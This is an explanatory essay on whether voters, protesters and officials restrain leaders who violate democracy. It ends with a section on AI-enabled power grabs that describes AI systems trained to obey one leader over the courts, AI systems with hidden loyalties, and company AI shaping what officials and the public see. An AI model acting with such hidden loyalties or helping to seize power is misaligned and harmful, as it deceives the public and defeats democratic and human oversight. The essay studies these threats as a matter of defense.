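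These figures describe one candidate acting alone. If voters punished a whole party, it could lose every seat it had won by less than 6.9 points. The Democrats won 235 seats in 2018, 17 more than a majority requires. If they held half of the 66 close seats, a 3.5-point penalty in every district would have cost them about 33 seats and control of the House. The Republicans won 241 seats in 2016, and would have kept their majority even if they had lost half of the 22 close seats. Whether such a small penalty restrains a party therefore depends on how many districts are close, which a party can partly control if it can redraw them.

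Presidential elections are more sensitive. In 2024, Trump won each of the seven main swing states by less than 6 points, so losing another 3.5 points to his opponent in those states would have cost him the presidency. But voters already knew that he had tried to overturn the 2020 election, so the result already included any penalty they imposed for it. Winning or losing doesn't prove whether voters cared about a candidate's violation, because we can't see how many votes he would have received without it.

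A violation can also gain a politician votes or seats. Suppose two candidates are level, and one loses 3.5 points to the other for closing polling stations in unfriendly areas. He now trails by 46.5% to 53.5%. To win, he would need the closures to keep more than about 13% of his rival's supporters from voting, which would be difficult with only a few closures. Redistricting is more useful to a politician, because it can produce more seats from the same votes.

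### What later elections add

In 2022, several candidates who denied that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election ran for secretary of state, the office that oversees elections in most American states. Those in Arizona, Michigan and Nevada lost. In Nevada, the Republican Joe Lombardo was elected governor on the same ballot on which Jim Marchant, an election denier, lost the race for secretary of state. Marchant's share of the vote was about 2 points lower than Lombardo's.

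Both men faced the same electorate, so the state's politics and the national mood alone cannot explain Marchant's defeat. But Lombardo was also the sheriff of the state's largest county and much better known. Other election deniers had little experience, raised little money or took unpopular positions on abortion, in the first national election after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it. Where Republicans had a large advantage, denial did not prevent candidates from winning. Diego Morales, who had questioned the 2020 result, became secretary of state in Indiana, and most of the House Republicans who had voted against certifying Biden's victory kept their seats. This pattern is consistent with a penalty of a few points, but also with several other explanations.

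Poland's 2023 election ended eight years of PiS government. The party's share of the vote fell from 43.6% in 2019 to 35.4%, but its total number of votes fell much less, from about 8.05 million to 7.64 million. Turnout had jumped to a record 74%. Even if PiS had kept every one of its 2019 votes, the larger electorate alone would have reduced its share to about 37%. Most of the fall therefore came from people who had not voted before, or had not voted in 2019, and chose other parties. (These are net figures, which can hide movement in both directions.)

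This resembles the backlash that Svolik found in Istanbul in 2019, where opponents of the ruling party who had previously stayed home turned out to vote. It is less clear that PiS's treatment of the courts and media brought Poles to the polls. Inflation had been very high, and a court close to the government had made nearly all abortions illegal, which set off huge protests. In the six-country survey, taken a few months after PiS lost power, only 39% of Poles opposed its manipulation of the electoral system. If that survey is representative, many people must have voted against PiS for other reasons.

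Hungary looks more like a case of voters objecting to a leader's violations, since 64% opposed Orbán's changes to the electoral system in the same survey. But the survey took place two years before he lost, and his party had won about 54% of the vote in 2022, when the changes were already old. After that election, inflation passed 25% in early 2023 and the economy then stagnated. In 2024 the president resigned over a pardon for a man who had helped to cover up child sexual abuse, and the scandal launched Péter Magyar's career as an opposition leader.

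Magyar also gave conservatives an alternative close to their own views. Having such an alternative makes voters more willing to punish violations of democracy, but also inflation or corruption, so the result cannot show which of these they were punishing. The electoral system that had long given Orbán's party extra seats then helped his opponents, who won 69% of the seats with 53% of the vote.

Experts sharply lowered their ratings of American democracy in the year before the midterm elections of November 2026. Even heavy Republican losses would be weak evidence that voters punished the party for violating democracy, because the president's party has gained House seats in only two midterms since the Second World War, in 1998 and 2002. Better evidence would come from comparing Republicans on the same ballot who had and had not supported violations, as in Nevada, or votes cast just before and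 just after a particular violation, as in Montana.

Voters can remove a leader who violates democracy even if they vote against him for other reasons, such as the price of bread. But an electoral check that relies on inflation will fail when the economy is doing well. These elections are better evidence that leaders who violate democracy can lose than that they lose because of the violations.

### Whether voters or leaders start the decline

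Voters' reactions are so hard to find in election results that they may not explain backsliding, as Larry Bartels argues in *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023). Using years of European surveys, he finds no large rise in public hostility to immigrants, the European Union or democracy that could account for the alarm about populism. Populist parties did gain support in some countries, but mostly by appealing to long-standing resentments.

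On Bartels's account, Hungarians and Poles did not ask for less democracy. Fidesz won in 2010 after a Socialist prime minister had admitted to lying about the economy, and PiS won in 2015 with a fairly conventional conservative campaign. The parties' leaders then used their power to weaken courts, media and electoral rules. Surveys before those elections would have given little warning of this, because it was the leaders who decided to attack democracy.

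Holliday and colleagues found that 66% of House Republicans voted against certifying the 2020 election, while only about a fifth of Republican voters would put their party above election rules. Experiments also find that hardly any voters reward a violation. Both results fit the view that leaders break democratic rules without public demand for it. If attacking the courts loses votes, a leader who attacks them is probably doing so for some other reason.

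Bartels's argument explains how backsliding begins better than it explains why it continues. Hungarians reelected Orbán three times after he started to change the rules, and Poles reelected PiS once. Svolik and colleagues found that supporters of the illiberal right were unusually tolerant of violations, which would make it safer for such parties to commit them. The two accounts are compatible, since leaders may decide to break the rules partly because they expect their voters to let them. Graham and Svolik describe democracy as "self-enforcing" when politicians respect the rules because they expect their own supporters to defeat them otherwise. A small penalty would then matter most for the violations it deters, which can't be counted from surveys or election results.

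Bartels doesn't claim that voters reliably defend democracy, and in his own American surveys he found many Republicans willing to accept undemocratic measures. He argues that such willingness can exist for decades without doing much harm, until a leader decides to use it. If he is right, a change in party leadership can endanger a democracy far faster than any change in public opinion, and polls showing that voters value democracy as much as ever would offer little reassurance.

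## From voting to protest

A leader whose voters stay loyal can still face marches, strikes and soldiers who ignore his orders. The candidate-choice experiments provide little evidence about this kind of *mobilization*, meaning collective action beyond voting. They measure whether a politician's own supporters defect, and most people who march against a leader never voted for him.

Voting is private, takes little effort and happens on a fixed date. Protest can start the same evening as a violation, but it is public, and protesters may lose a day's pay or their job, or spend a night in jail. It also needs far fewer people than winning an election does. A president who won 52% of the vote and keeps all of his supporters is safe at the next election. But if one in ten of the other 48% protested, that would be nearly 5% of voters, or about 7 million people in a country with 150 million voters.

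Protesters also don't have to back the other party. A conservative can march against the closing of parliament in May and vote conservative in June. Some Poles in Jacob's experiment disapproved of their candidate's violation but kept voting for him. They could, in principle, protest without helping the party they dislike. It is less certain that they would, since disapproving in a survey takes little effort.

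Unlike an election, a protest can remove a leader only by changing the behavior of other people, such as the legislators who pass his laws, the workers who keep the airports open and the soldiers who guard his office.

### Why citizens need each other to resist

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) sets out the best-known theory of how citizens restrain a ruler. It treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem. A ruler respects limits only if breaking them is against his interests, and that depends on enough citizens resisting together. They must therefore agree on what counts as a transgression, and each must expect the others to act, because someone who resists alone suffers for it without changing anything.

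Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, add that collective punishment needs a shared standard for what deserves it. An institution such as a court can supply that standard if its rules are clear, open and stable. A partisan double standard undermines it. If each party's supporters recognize only the other party's violations, the two sides will not unite to punish any violation.

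Even citizens who agree may not act together, because a ruler can divide them by favoring one side. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui 2012) illustrates this with a game for a leader and two citizens, based on Weingast's model. The leader can take 6 units from a citizen but keeps only 3, and the rest is lost. He fails only if both citizens resist, and each citizen who resists loses 1 unit whether or not the resistance works.

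If he robs both Ann and Beth, each loses 6 if they stay quiet and 1 if they resist together, so both benefit from stopping him. Suppose instead that he robs only Ann and gives Beth 1 of the 3 units he keeps. The table shows what each gains or loses.

| | Beth stays quiet | Beth resists |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays quiet | Ann −6, Beth +1 | Ann −6, Beth 0 |
| Ann resists | Ann −7, Beth +1 | Ann −1, Beth −1 |

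Beth does better by staying quiet, whatever Ann does. Ann can see this, so she stays quiet too. The leader ends up with 2 units instead of the 6 he could have had by robbing both, but nobody challenges him. In politics, Beth's share might be a tax cut or a friendly judge.

Weingast's answer is that the game repeats. If Beth abandons Ann now, Ann will not help her later, and the leader can rob them both from then on. Let d be how much Beth values the next round compared with this one. Helping Ann costs her 1 now and nothing afterwards, while staying quiet earns her 1 now and then loses her 6 in every later round. She should help if

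−1 ≥ 1 − 6d / (1 − d)

which is true whenever d is at least 1/4. Even a fairly short-sighted Beth should therefore defend Ann, as long as she believes that Ann would do the same for her.

Cason and Mui point out that repetition helps the leader too, because he can punish Beth for helping by making her the next victim. They tested this with students in the United States and Australia, who earned real money from the game. In the later rounds, leaders robbed someone 92.5% of the time when the groups changed every round and the citizens could not communicate. The rate fell to 67.4% when the same three people played together for 50 rounds, and below 45% when the two citizens could also privately tell each other whether they intended to resist.

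Whether the two citizens resisted together depended on the favored one. They did so at most 4% of the time when she had not signaled that she would resist, and 48 to 70% of the time when both had signaled it. Leaders also retaliated against favored citizens who resisted. When the researchers hid favored citizens' identities from the leader, the share of them who resisted rose from 12.8% to 30.2%.

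A later experiment, *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), found that letting citizens write freely to each other raised the rate of successful joint resistance from 15% to 58%.

These are observed acts rather than stated intentions, though the stakes were a few dollars and nobody risked arrest. In the game, the victim also cannot win without the person the leader has favored. In a real country, a leader's opponents may be numerous enough to resist without any of his supporters. The experiments help explain why a leader benefits from his supporters' silence, but they can't establish whether his opponents need those supporters' help.

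### When a court sounds the alarm

Citizens may find it easier to agree that a leader has gone too far if judges or other officials tell them so. In *Beautiful Spark of Democracy*, a Radboud University dissertation, Van Lit (2025) tested whether such a warning would also lead people to protest. In the summer of 2023, about 9,200 Dutch, French and German respondents read a news item about an invented proposal by Norway's prime minister to create a body, with members chosen by the prime minister, that could either revoke public broadcasters' licenses or dismiss Supreme Court judges.

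In some versions, the Supreme Court strongly opposed the proposal. Depending on the version, the prime minister gave no reason for it, said it would fight corruption, or openly said it would increase the government's control. Respondents rated how the proposal would affect Norwegian democracy on a seven-point scale. They then imagined living in Norway and said whether they would respond with actions such as signing a petition, putting up a poster, contacting a politician or joining a demonstration.

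The court's opposition made the proposal seem slightly less democratic, by 0.10 points, while the prime minister's promise to fight corruption made it seem more democratic, by 0.19 points. When the prime minister made this promise and the judges were defending their own jobs, the court's opposition made no detectable difference, perhaps because the judges seemed self-interested.

The court's warning did not make people more willing to take any of the actions. Fewer people were willing to act when the prime minister gave corruption as his reason, and more were willing when he admitted wanting control. Respondents were more willing to join a lawful demonstration for judges than for broadcasters. Van Lit suggests this may be because Israel's protests over its courts were in the news at the time.

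This is weak evidence that warnings from officials fail to mobilize people. Respondents rated the proposal near the bottom of the scale even without the court's warning, so the warning could add little. They were also imagining themselves in another country, with no parties, friends or crowds to influence them. A real ruling might matter more for giving thousands of people the same reason to protest on the same day than for what they learn from it about the law.

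We also don't know how many respondents would have done what they said. It is easy to promise to sign a petition or to join a demonstration that the police have banned, but joining the demonstration is much harder than signing the petition. Surveys of people who did protest avoid this problem. In *Mobilizing against Democratic Backsliding*, Blackington and colleagues asked protesters in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania why they had taken part. But such surveys leave out everyone who stayed at home, so they can't identify how protesters differ from them.

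### When politicians turn on one of their own

Warnings from other politicians can reduce a violator's votes, though it is unclear whether they cause protest. *Countering Authoritarian Behavior in Democracies* (Hobolt and Osnabrügge, 2024) reports a candidate-choice experiment with 4,012 English voters in February 2021. Every candidate had caused either an authoritarian controversy, such as by arguing that the government may ignore courts in a crisis, or an ordinary one, such as by having an affair or misusing expenses. Members of Parliament (MPs) from the candidate's own party or another party then reacted in one of several ways. The table compares each reaction with no reaction.

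| How other MPs reacted | Change in support, in points |
|---|---|
| Defended the candidate | +2.8 |
| Criticized the candidate | −2.9 |
| Refused to work with the candidate | −5.8 |
| Called for the candidate's expulsion from the parliamentary party | −7.4 |

Hobolt and Osnabrügge argue that voters take a reaction more seriously when the politicians behind it have something to lose. Criticizing a candidate is routine, but demanding an expulsion is harder to take back. A reaction from the candidate's own party also hurt the candidate more than the same reaction from another party, but only by 1.8 points.

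The effect depended on the opponent's party. When an undemocratic candidate from the voter's own party faced someone from another party who had an ordinary scandal, the strongest reactions reduced the undemocratic candidate's support by about 5 points. When the opponent was from the same party, they reduced it by 13. As in Graham and Svolik's experiment, voters were more willing to punish an undemocratic candidate when they didn't have to change parties.

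The MPs' reactions hurt candidates with ordinary scandals about as much as those with authoritarian ones, even though the MPs always gave damage to democracy as their reason. Voters may therefore have been responding to a candidate's isolation rather than to the threat to democracy. Without a reaction from colleagues, voters did not consistently see authoritarian behavior as worse than ordinary scandals. They rated governing without Parliament in a crisis as no greater a threat to democracy than ignoring constituents' messages. All of these results come from hypothetical votes, and none of the experiments with officials or politicians recorded whether anyone signed a petition, donated or marched.

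### A public that resents the protesters

Resistance can also backfire if people blame the protesters for the conflict. In *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, Topaz (2026) explores this with a mathematical model in which behavior that pays off becomes more common. Disruptors break democratic norms, defenders confront those who do, and a "non-punishing public" excuses the disruptors and penalizes the defenders.

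The model assumes that defenders beat disruptors in a direct contest, but do worse than the non-punishing public even when nobody is breaking the rules, because constant vigilance takes effort. It also assumes that disruptors do well when nearly everyone is non-punishing. Under some payoffs, the population cycles. Defenders drive out disruptors, people tire of the defenders and stop punishing anyone, and the disruptors return. Under others, disruptors and the non-punishing public coexist and the defenders disappear.

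Whether any real public behaves like this depends on the assumption that the people who excuse violations are largely the same people who resent those who confront them. Topaz acknowledges that nobody has tested this directly. The evidence for such resentment comes mainly from studies of uncivil debates and of extreme or violent protest, so it may not apply to peaceful marches. The resentment may also depend on who is protesting. In *Democratic Hypocrisy: Unequal Tolerance for Protest in Germany*, an experiment with 5,000 people, respondents reacted differently to the same road blockade depending on whether farmers or climate activists had set it up.

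### South Korea, December 2024

Late on December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Thousands of people gathered outside while legislators climbed fences to get in and their staff blocked the doors with furniture. About two and a half hours after the declaration, the 190 legislators who had reached the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn.

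Eighteen of the 190 belonged to Yoon's People Power Party (PPP), whose leader had condemned the declaration almost at once. Their votes were not needed, since 151 were enough and the opposition had supplied 172. But impeaching Yoon took 200 votes, and the opposition held only 192 seats. The first attempt failed because nearly all PPP legislators boycotted the vote. A week later, after more mass demonstrations, a second attempt passed with 204 votes, at least 12 of them from the PPP. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon in April 2025.

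In a Gallup Korea poll shortly before the second vote, 75% of South Koreans favored impeachment, but about two-thirds of the supporters of Yoon's party, the PPP, opposed it. Some of them may have disliked martial law but not wanted to hand the presidency to the opposition. Young women, most of whom had voted against Yoon in 2022, were especially prominent in the crowds calling for his removal. His defenders also held large rallies, and in January 2025 some of them stormed a court that had approved his arrest.

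The PPP's candidate in the June 2025 election had opposed the impeachment and still won 41% of the vote, compared with Yoon's 49% in 2022. A former PPP leader running for a smaller party won another 8%. Their combined share was about the same as Yoon's, so few conservative voters seem to have moved to the left, even after an open attempt to shut down the legislature.

Troops moved slowly, and commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators from the building. The Constitutional Court said the Assembly had time to vote because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police did their duties only half-heartedly.

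### Israel, 2023

In January 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu's new government announced plans to give itself control over appointing judges and to let a bare majority in parliament override the Supreme Court. Huge crowds protested every week until the Hamas attack of October 7. Most of the protesters came from the half of the electorate that had voted against the coalition.

Many of the government's supporters saw the plan as a way to make unelected judges answer to voters, which fits the majoritarian idea of democracy that Wunsch and colleagues studied in Poland. About 200,000 of them rallied for it in Jerusalem in April 2023. But a poll that month by Israel's Channel 13 gave Netanyahu's party, Likud, only 20 seats, down from the 32 it had won in November 2022. Benny Gantz's centrist party, an acceptable alternative for some on the moderate right, gained the most. Likud later recovered part of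 its support, and voters also had other complaints, including security and the cost of living.

The turning point came in March, when the defense minister, Yoav Gallant of Likud, called for a pause because anger among reservists was endangering the country's security. Netanyahu announced the next day that he was firing Gallant. Crowds filled the streets that night, and in the morning the main labor federation called a general strike that grounded departing flights. Netanyahu suspended the plan within a day, and Gallant kept his job.

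The success was partial. In July, the coalition's 64 members unanimously passed a law that stopped judges from striking down government decisions as unreasonable, even though more than 1,000 air force reservists had threatened to stop serving. The Supreme Court overturned the law in January 2024 by eight votes to seven. In March 2025, parliament gave politicians more influence over judicial appointments after all, starting after the next election.

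### The United States, 2025 and 2026

Americans held more than 40,000 protests in the first year or so of Donald Trump's second term, about four times as many as in the same period of his first. The largest were the "No Kings" marches, which by the organizers' estimates drew about 5 million people in June 2025 and 7 million in October. Seven million is only about 2% of the population, and less than a tenth of the 75 million votes Kamala Harris received in 2024.

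Few of the marchers seem to have been Trump's voters. The sociologist Dana Fisher, who surveys demonstrators in Washington, found that the crowds were overwhelmingly left-leaning. This is partly because Democrats protest more in general. YouGov found that they are more likely than Republicans to consider many kinds of protest acceptable and to have taken part in them. Trump also kept most of his party's support. In November 2025, Gallup found that 84% of Republicans approved of his performance, compared with 36% of all Americans.

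Judges and Republican politicians handed Trump some of his clearest defeats. In December 2025, the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a legal challenge continued, and he soon announced he was withdrawing troops from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. The same month, Indiana's Senate rejected a new congressional district map he had demanded. Twenty-one Republicans joined all ten Democrats in voting against it, despite his threats to back challengers in their primaries.

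The effect of the protests is harder to judge. In January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed two residents, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Tens of thousands of people marched, and many businesses closed for a day. After the second death, some Republicans in Congress called for an investigation. The administration replaced the commander in charge and announced in February that the operation would end. The protests probably contributed to this, but the videos of the shootings, the lawsuits and the criticism from Republicans may have as well.

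### Whether resistance needed the leader's supporters

In all three countries, opponents of the leader could hold large protests without his voters, but they often could not win without people he depended on. Eight PPP legislators had to vote for Yoon's impeachment, and Indiana's ten Democratic senators could not have stopped the new map on their own. Netanyahu held out against weeks of marches, then gave way after his defense minister spoke out and as a strike was closing the country. These people had to refuse the leader something at a particular moment, but they did not have to support the other side or even oppose him in general.

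The loyalty of ordinary supporters still matters, because it affects how risky such a refusal is. A legislator whose voters love the leader may lose the next primary for opposing him, which helps explain why most of the PPP's legislators boycotted the first impeachment vote. If Bartels is right that politicians rather than voters begin democratic decline, a leader's colleagues may also be best placed to stop it. But they have to act in time, and Capoccia (2026), in *Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies*, treats timing as a central difficulty for democrats who confront an illiberal government. Early steps are easy to excuse, but by the time the danger is obvious, the leader may already control the courts or the army.

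These cases were also easier for protesters than many others. Large protests failed to remove the governments of Venezuela in 2017 and Belarus in 2020, where the security forces stayed loyal. None of the three leaders here had majority support. Yoon's approval was around 20% before he declared martial law, Netanyahu's coalition had won about half the vote, and Trump's approval was well below 50% when the largest marches took place. A leader with the support of 60% of the country would face fewer potential protesters, and his legislators and generals would have more to lose by siding with the protesters.

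## Would a leader's own supporters resist an AI-enabled power grab?

Leaders in South Korea, Israel and the United States suffered defeats when soldiers, legislators or other people they depended on refused to cooperate. AI could eventually do much of the work of soldiers and officials, and a leader who no longer needed them could ignore their refusal.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought were most concerned about AI workforces that obey a single leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and powerful AI that only a few people can use. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and seizing power has usually taken many willing helpers. In *Extreme power concentration*, an overview for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that with enough AI, a small group might manage without helpers.

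### Who might seize power, and how

In the most direct case, an elected leader replaces soldiers or officials with AI that obeys him. A military could train its AI systems to be loyal to the head of state instead of the law, and he could then order them to surround the legislature. He might not need many of these systems. 80,000 Hours points to coups in which a few battalions took power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

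The same could happen more quietly in the civil service. If AI systems managed the voter rolls, a leader could have his opponents removed from them without any official's agreement, and nobody would be there to leak the order to a newspaper.

A government could also introduce AI gradually, for surveillance and selective enforcement. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI systems can enable authoritarian practices in democracies step by step, and that governments have adopted many of these systems in the name of efficiency, modernization and public safety.

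The United States already has some of the tools. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2026), the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration agency, ICE, collect residents' personal information from separate government databases, track immigrants and their allies with license-plate cameras, and break into people's phones without their knowledge. This surveillance isn't itself a power grab, but a government that wanted to stay in office could search the records of everyone who attended an opposition rally for unpaid fines and mistakes on tax returns. It could then prosecute only those people, and each case might be legally sound.

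A company executive might gain power without a party or an election. In a scenario 80,000 Hours invented, a firm called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on a US government council that controls AI development. By 2035, systems from Apex and another company draft most of the council's proposals and control what information its members see. The two companies' executives could take over openly but don't need to. Ordinary people get their news and advice through the same companies' systems, and nothing they read suggests a problem.

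### The pessimistic argument

The experiments on democratic violations suggest an argument that the public would fail to stop an elected leader who used AI in these ways. It has four premises:

1. Most of a leader's supporters stay with him when he violates democracy.
2. An AI-enabled power grab would look to them like the violations in the experiments.
3. Without these supporters, resistance would be too small or come too late.
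4. AI would reduce the leader's need for the public's cooperation, so late resistance would fail.

The argument needs all four. If the leader still depended on people to run the ports and power stations, for example, a general strike could bring him down even if his supporters had not resisted the power grab.

There is good evidence that most supporters would still vote for a leader who violated democracy. In Graham and Svolik's contests between the parties, only about 13% of a candidate's supporters abandoned him over an ordinary violation. But the experiments don't show that the other 87% would help him seize power or keep working as usual while he did. Those who disapprove but vote for him anyway might refuse an illegal order at work, because refusing would not put the other party in office.

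### Whether supporters would recognize a power grab

Canceling an election and sending armed drones to the legislature is far worse than closing polling stations or the other violations Graham and Svolik tested. Their 13% figure could therefore greatly underestimate how many supporters would abandon a president who did this. But most might still stay. Even after Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, most of his party's supporters opposed impeaching him.

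A leader who had the choice would probably avoid such a scene. He could present AI officials as cheaper and more honest than the bureaucrats they replaced. The dangerous change might be a single instruction for the systems to obey him over the courts. If the instruction was secret, the public might learn of it only when the systems ignored a ruling. Unlike a cancelled election, a software change would not give everyone the same signal to protest.

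Americans do agree on one rule about military AI. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 79% of respondents, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans, said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. This rule would not prevent a coup, because that human could be the president. Requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them, would address the danger more directly.

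People might also miss a power grab if AI makes events harder to follow, which 80,000 Hours calls "epistemic interference". Companies and governments may hide what their systems can do, and AI may advance too quickly for most people to keep up. People may also come to rely on AI advisers that favor the companies that built them. 80,000 Hours considers this less well studied than the other dangers it describes, and accepts that people may be hard to manipulate. If AI did hide a power grab, party loyalty would hardly matter, because the leader's opponents would not notice it either.

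A gradual expansion of surveillance is closest to the violations in the experiments, since each step has a respectable excuse and people can judge it by which party is in office. People already seem to judge data collection this way. *Political Affiliation Influences Our Fear of Data Collection*, in Scientific American, reports that in the summer of 2020, when Trump was president, Republicans were 9 points more likely than Democrats to accept government data collection to prevent terrorism. A year later, under Biden, Democrats were 9 points more likely than Republicans to accept it.

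Opinions about the government's handling of AI have shifted in a similar way. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans how confident they were that the government could regulate AI effectively. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% in 2024 to 61% in February 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. Much else changed between these surveys besides the president's party, so we can't be sure that it caused the shift.

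*Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) tested whether Americans accept more limits on civil liberties when a warning about conflict with China comes from their own side. In an October 2023 experiment, 3,281 Americans read such a warning from a think tank, which the text randomly described as nonpartisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning. bin Oslan expected that they would accept more limits when the warning came from their own side, but the results did not clearly support this.

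Mentioning either party did affect answers to some questions. When the think tank was nonpartisan, Democrats and Republicans were only 0.08 points apart on a seven-point scale about whether the authorities should inspect social media content more often. When it leaned toward either party, Democrats were 0.34 to 0.48 points more supportive than Republicans. Biden was president at the time, so bin Oslan suggests that people may care less about who gives the warning than about who would get the power. He came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and it would take a new experiment to confirm it.

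A company executive could not rely on such loyalty, because he has no party. But AI companies are gaining partisan reputations. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a Harris Poll in which the companies' reputations had shifted to the right, except Anthropic's, on which Republicans and Democrats were only 1 point apart. An executive allied with a president might also benefit from the loyalty of the president's voters.

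Having no party could also help him, because voters can't remove a company executive. People who objected to his growing power would have to persuade the government to restrain him, and their leaders might prefer to work with him.

### Experiments on political uses of AI

No experiment seems to have tested how a leader's supporters would react to an AI-enabled power grab. The closest evidence concerns milder uses of AI, mainly in election campaigns and surveillance.

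In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke first asked a representative sample of 1,199 Americans about particular uses of AI. Between 64% and 70% thought each of five deceptive uses, such as fake videos of a candidate, violated campaign norms. In June 2024, the researchers ran the experiment on whether people punish parties for such deception. Its 4,451 respondents were about equally divided among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

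Neither party became significantly less popular with any of these groups. The researchers also ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to disregard, rather than just too small to detect. They ruled out a substantial change in any group.

Partisan loyalty doesn't seem to explain this, since independents and opponents didn't rate the deceiving party lower either. A short text about some candidates may have been too weak to change anyone's opinion of a whole party. Opponents may also have disliked the party too much already for their ratings to fall further. The experiment measured how favorably people saw the parties, not how they would vote, and a voter could abandon a deceptive candidate without thinking less of the candidate's party.

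The deception had a clearer effect on people's views of AI. In a separate experiment with 1,985 people, 38% of those who read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns wanted an immediate halt to the development and use of powerful AI, compared with 29% of those who read nothing about AI in campaigns. In the experiment on party popularity, Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party had used AI deceptively.

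Voters can demand limits on AI without abandoning their party, which may be an easier way to object. Such demands might stop a leader who had not yet acquired the AI he needed. They would be less useful if his party controlled the legislature that had to pass the limits.

Organizations may have more to lose than parties. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine a campaign contacting them about a political issue they cared about. The contact came from a human or a chatbot and was meant either to inform them or to change their minds.

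People in both countries found the chatbot less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions, and they trusted the organization behind it less. Persuasion had similar effects, even when a human did it. The study varied the type of contact but not the party responsible, so the results can't show whether people would be more forgiving of their own side. They suggest that a company or campaign group without a loyal following could lose trust by using AI for politics.

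Karpa and Rochlitz (2024), in *Authoritarian Surveillance and Public Support for Digital Governance Solutions*, studied something closer to a tool of repression. In the fall of 2022, they described a government platform to 2,462 Russians and to 1,000 people each in Estonia, Germany, Turkey and the United States. The platform would make it easier to deal with the bureaucracy, but could also combine citizens' data with security-camera footage to catch people who broke the law. They told some respondents that the government could use it to ban people from public transport for joining an unauthorized protest.

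In Russia, 70.1% of respondents who weren't given this information approved of the system, compared with 45.9% of those who were. Approval also fell significantly in Estonia, Germany and Turkey. Americans were more skeptical even without the information. Their approval fell from 45.9% to about 41%, which could be due to chance. The researchers divided 1,000 Americans among four versions of the description, so they could easily have missed a real drop of 5 points.

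American liberals and conservatives approved of the protest-tracking system at similar rates, 43% and 40%, Karpa reports in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*. He suggests that Democrats may have pictured the Capitol rioters and Republicans the Black Lives Matter protesters. The description named no leader or party, so each side could imagine the system watching its opponents. Approval might split along party lines once a particular president started using it.

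The drop in approval elsewhere is encouraging, because many people objected once researchers told them that a convenient system can also punish dissent. But a real government would emphasize the convenience, and Karpa and Rochlitz found that Russians who got their news mainly from state-controlled media were more likely to approve of the system.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,201 people read about government operations that used AI. The experiment measured their trust in government and feelings of control, but did not compare reactions to different parties.

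A direct test would describe the same power grab to everyone, but vary whether the respondent's own party or the other one was behind it, and whether soldiers or AI systems carried it out. It would also have to ask what people would do besides vote. Even then, respondents would be predicting their reaction to something no democracy has yet experienced.

### Whether the opposition would be enough

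If supporters stay loyal, everyone else may still be numerous enough to resist. Suppose that a leader's supporters are 45% of the electorate and that 13.1% of them turn against him, the same share as in Graham and Svolik's contests between the parties. They would add

0.45 × 13.1 = 5.9 points

to the opposition, which would grow from 55% to 60.9% of the electorate. The table shows the same calculation for more popular leaders.

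| Leader's supporters | Opposition before | Supporters who turn against him | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 5.9% | 60.9% |
| 55% | 45% | 7.2% | 52.2% |
| 60% | 40% | 7.9% | 47.9% |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The 13.1% comes from contests in which defecting was easier than it is in most real elections. A blatant power grab could drive away many more supporters, while a leader with friendly news outlets might lose fewer. The calculation also counts everyone who does not support the leader as an opponent, although many of them may not care about politics.

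Most importantly, it counts opinions rather than actions. If 4% of the 55% protested, the crowd would amount to 2.2% of the electorate. If the supporters who had turned against the leader protested at the same rate, they would add another 0.24% of the electorate, making the crowd about a tenth larger. Where the leader's opponents are a majority, the number of protesters depends little on his former supporters. Their presence could still matter if it convinced his legislators and generals that his supporters were abandoning him.

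The larger difficulty may be getting opponents to act in time. A government that watches its citizens can frighten them before it arrests anyone. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) found in a survey experiment in Kazakhstan that people say less about politics when they believe the state is watching. Kazakhstan is an autocracy, and citizens of a democracy might be less afraid because they can still expect the courts to protect them. They could lose this confidence if the government prosecuted a few prominent critics.

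Selective surveillance also makes it harder for citizens to unite, because most of them are not targets. In *Technology and Liberty*, Karpa and Rochlitz (2026) had 3,165 Germans choose between surveillance systems that differed in whom they monitored and what legal safeguards they had. People who believed strongly that effort should determine economic success preferred surveillance aimed at welfare recipients and immigrants, whatever their own economic position. People who felt deprived, or who thought one group can gain only at another's expense, were more willing to accept surveillance of everyone.

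Public support for surveillance may depend as much on how a government describes its targets as on who they are. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports an American study in which almost 70% supported tracking the phone of someone who seemed likely to commit a crime, but more people opposed than supported tracking those who attended protests. A leader would therefore have reason to call protesters criminals, and an AI system said to predict crimes could make the label seem objective.

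People who expect to be targets of a surveillance system seem to object to it more. In Karpa's American data, 33% of people under 30 approved of the system that could identify protesters, compared with 51% of those aged 60 and over. Karpa suggests that younger people, who had grown up with large protest movements, could more easily imagine the system identifying them.

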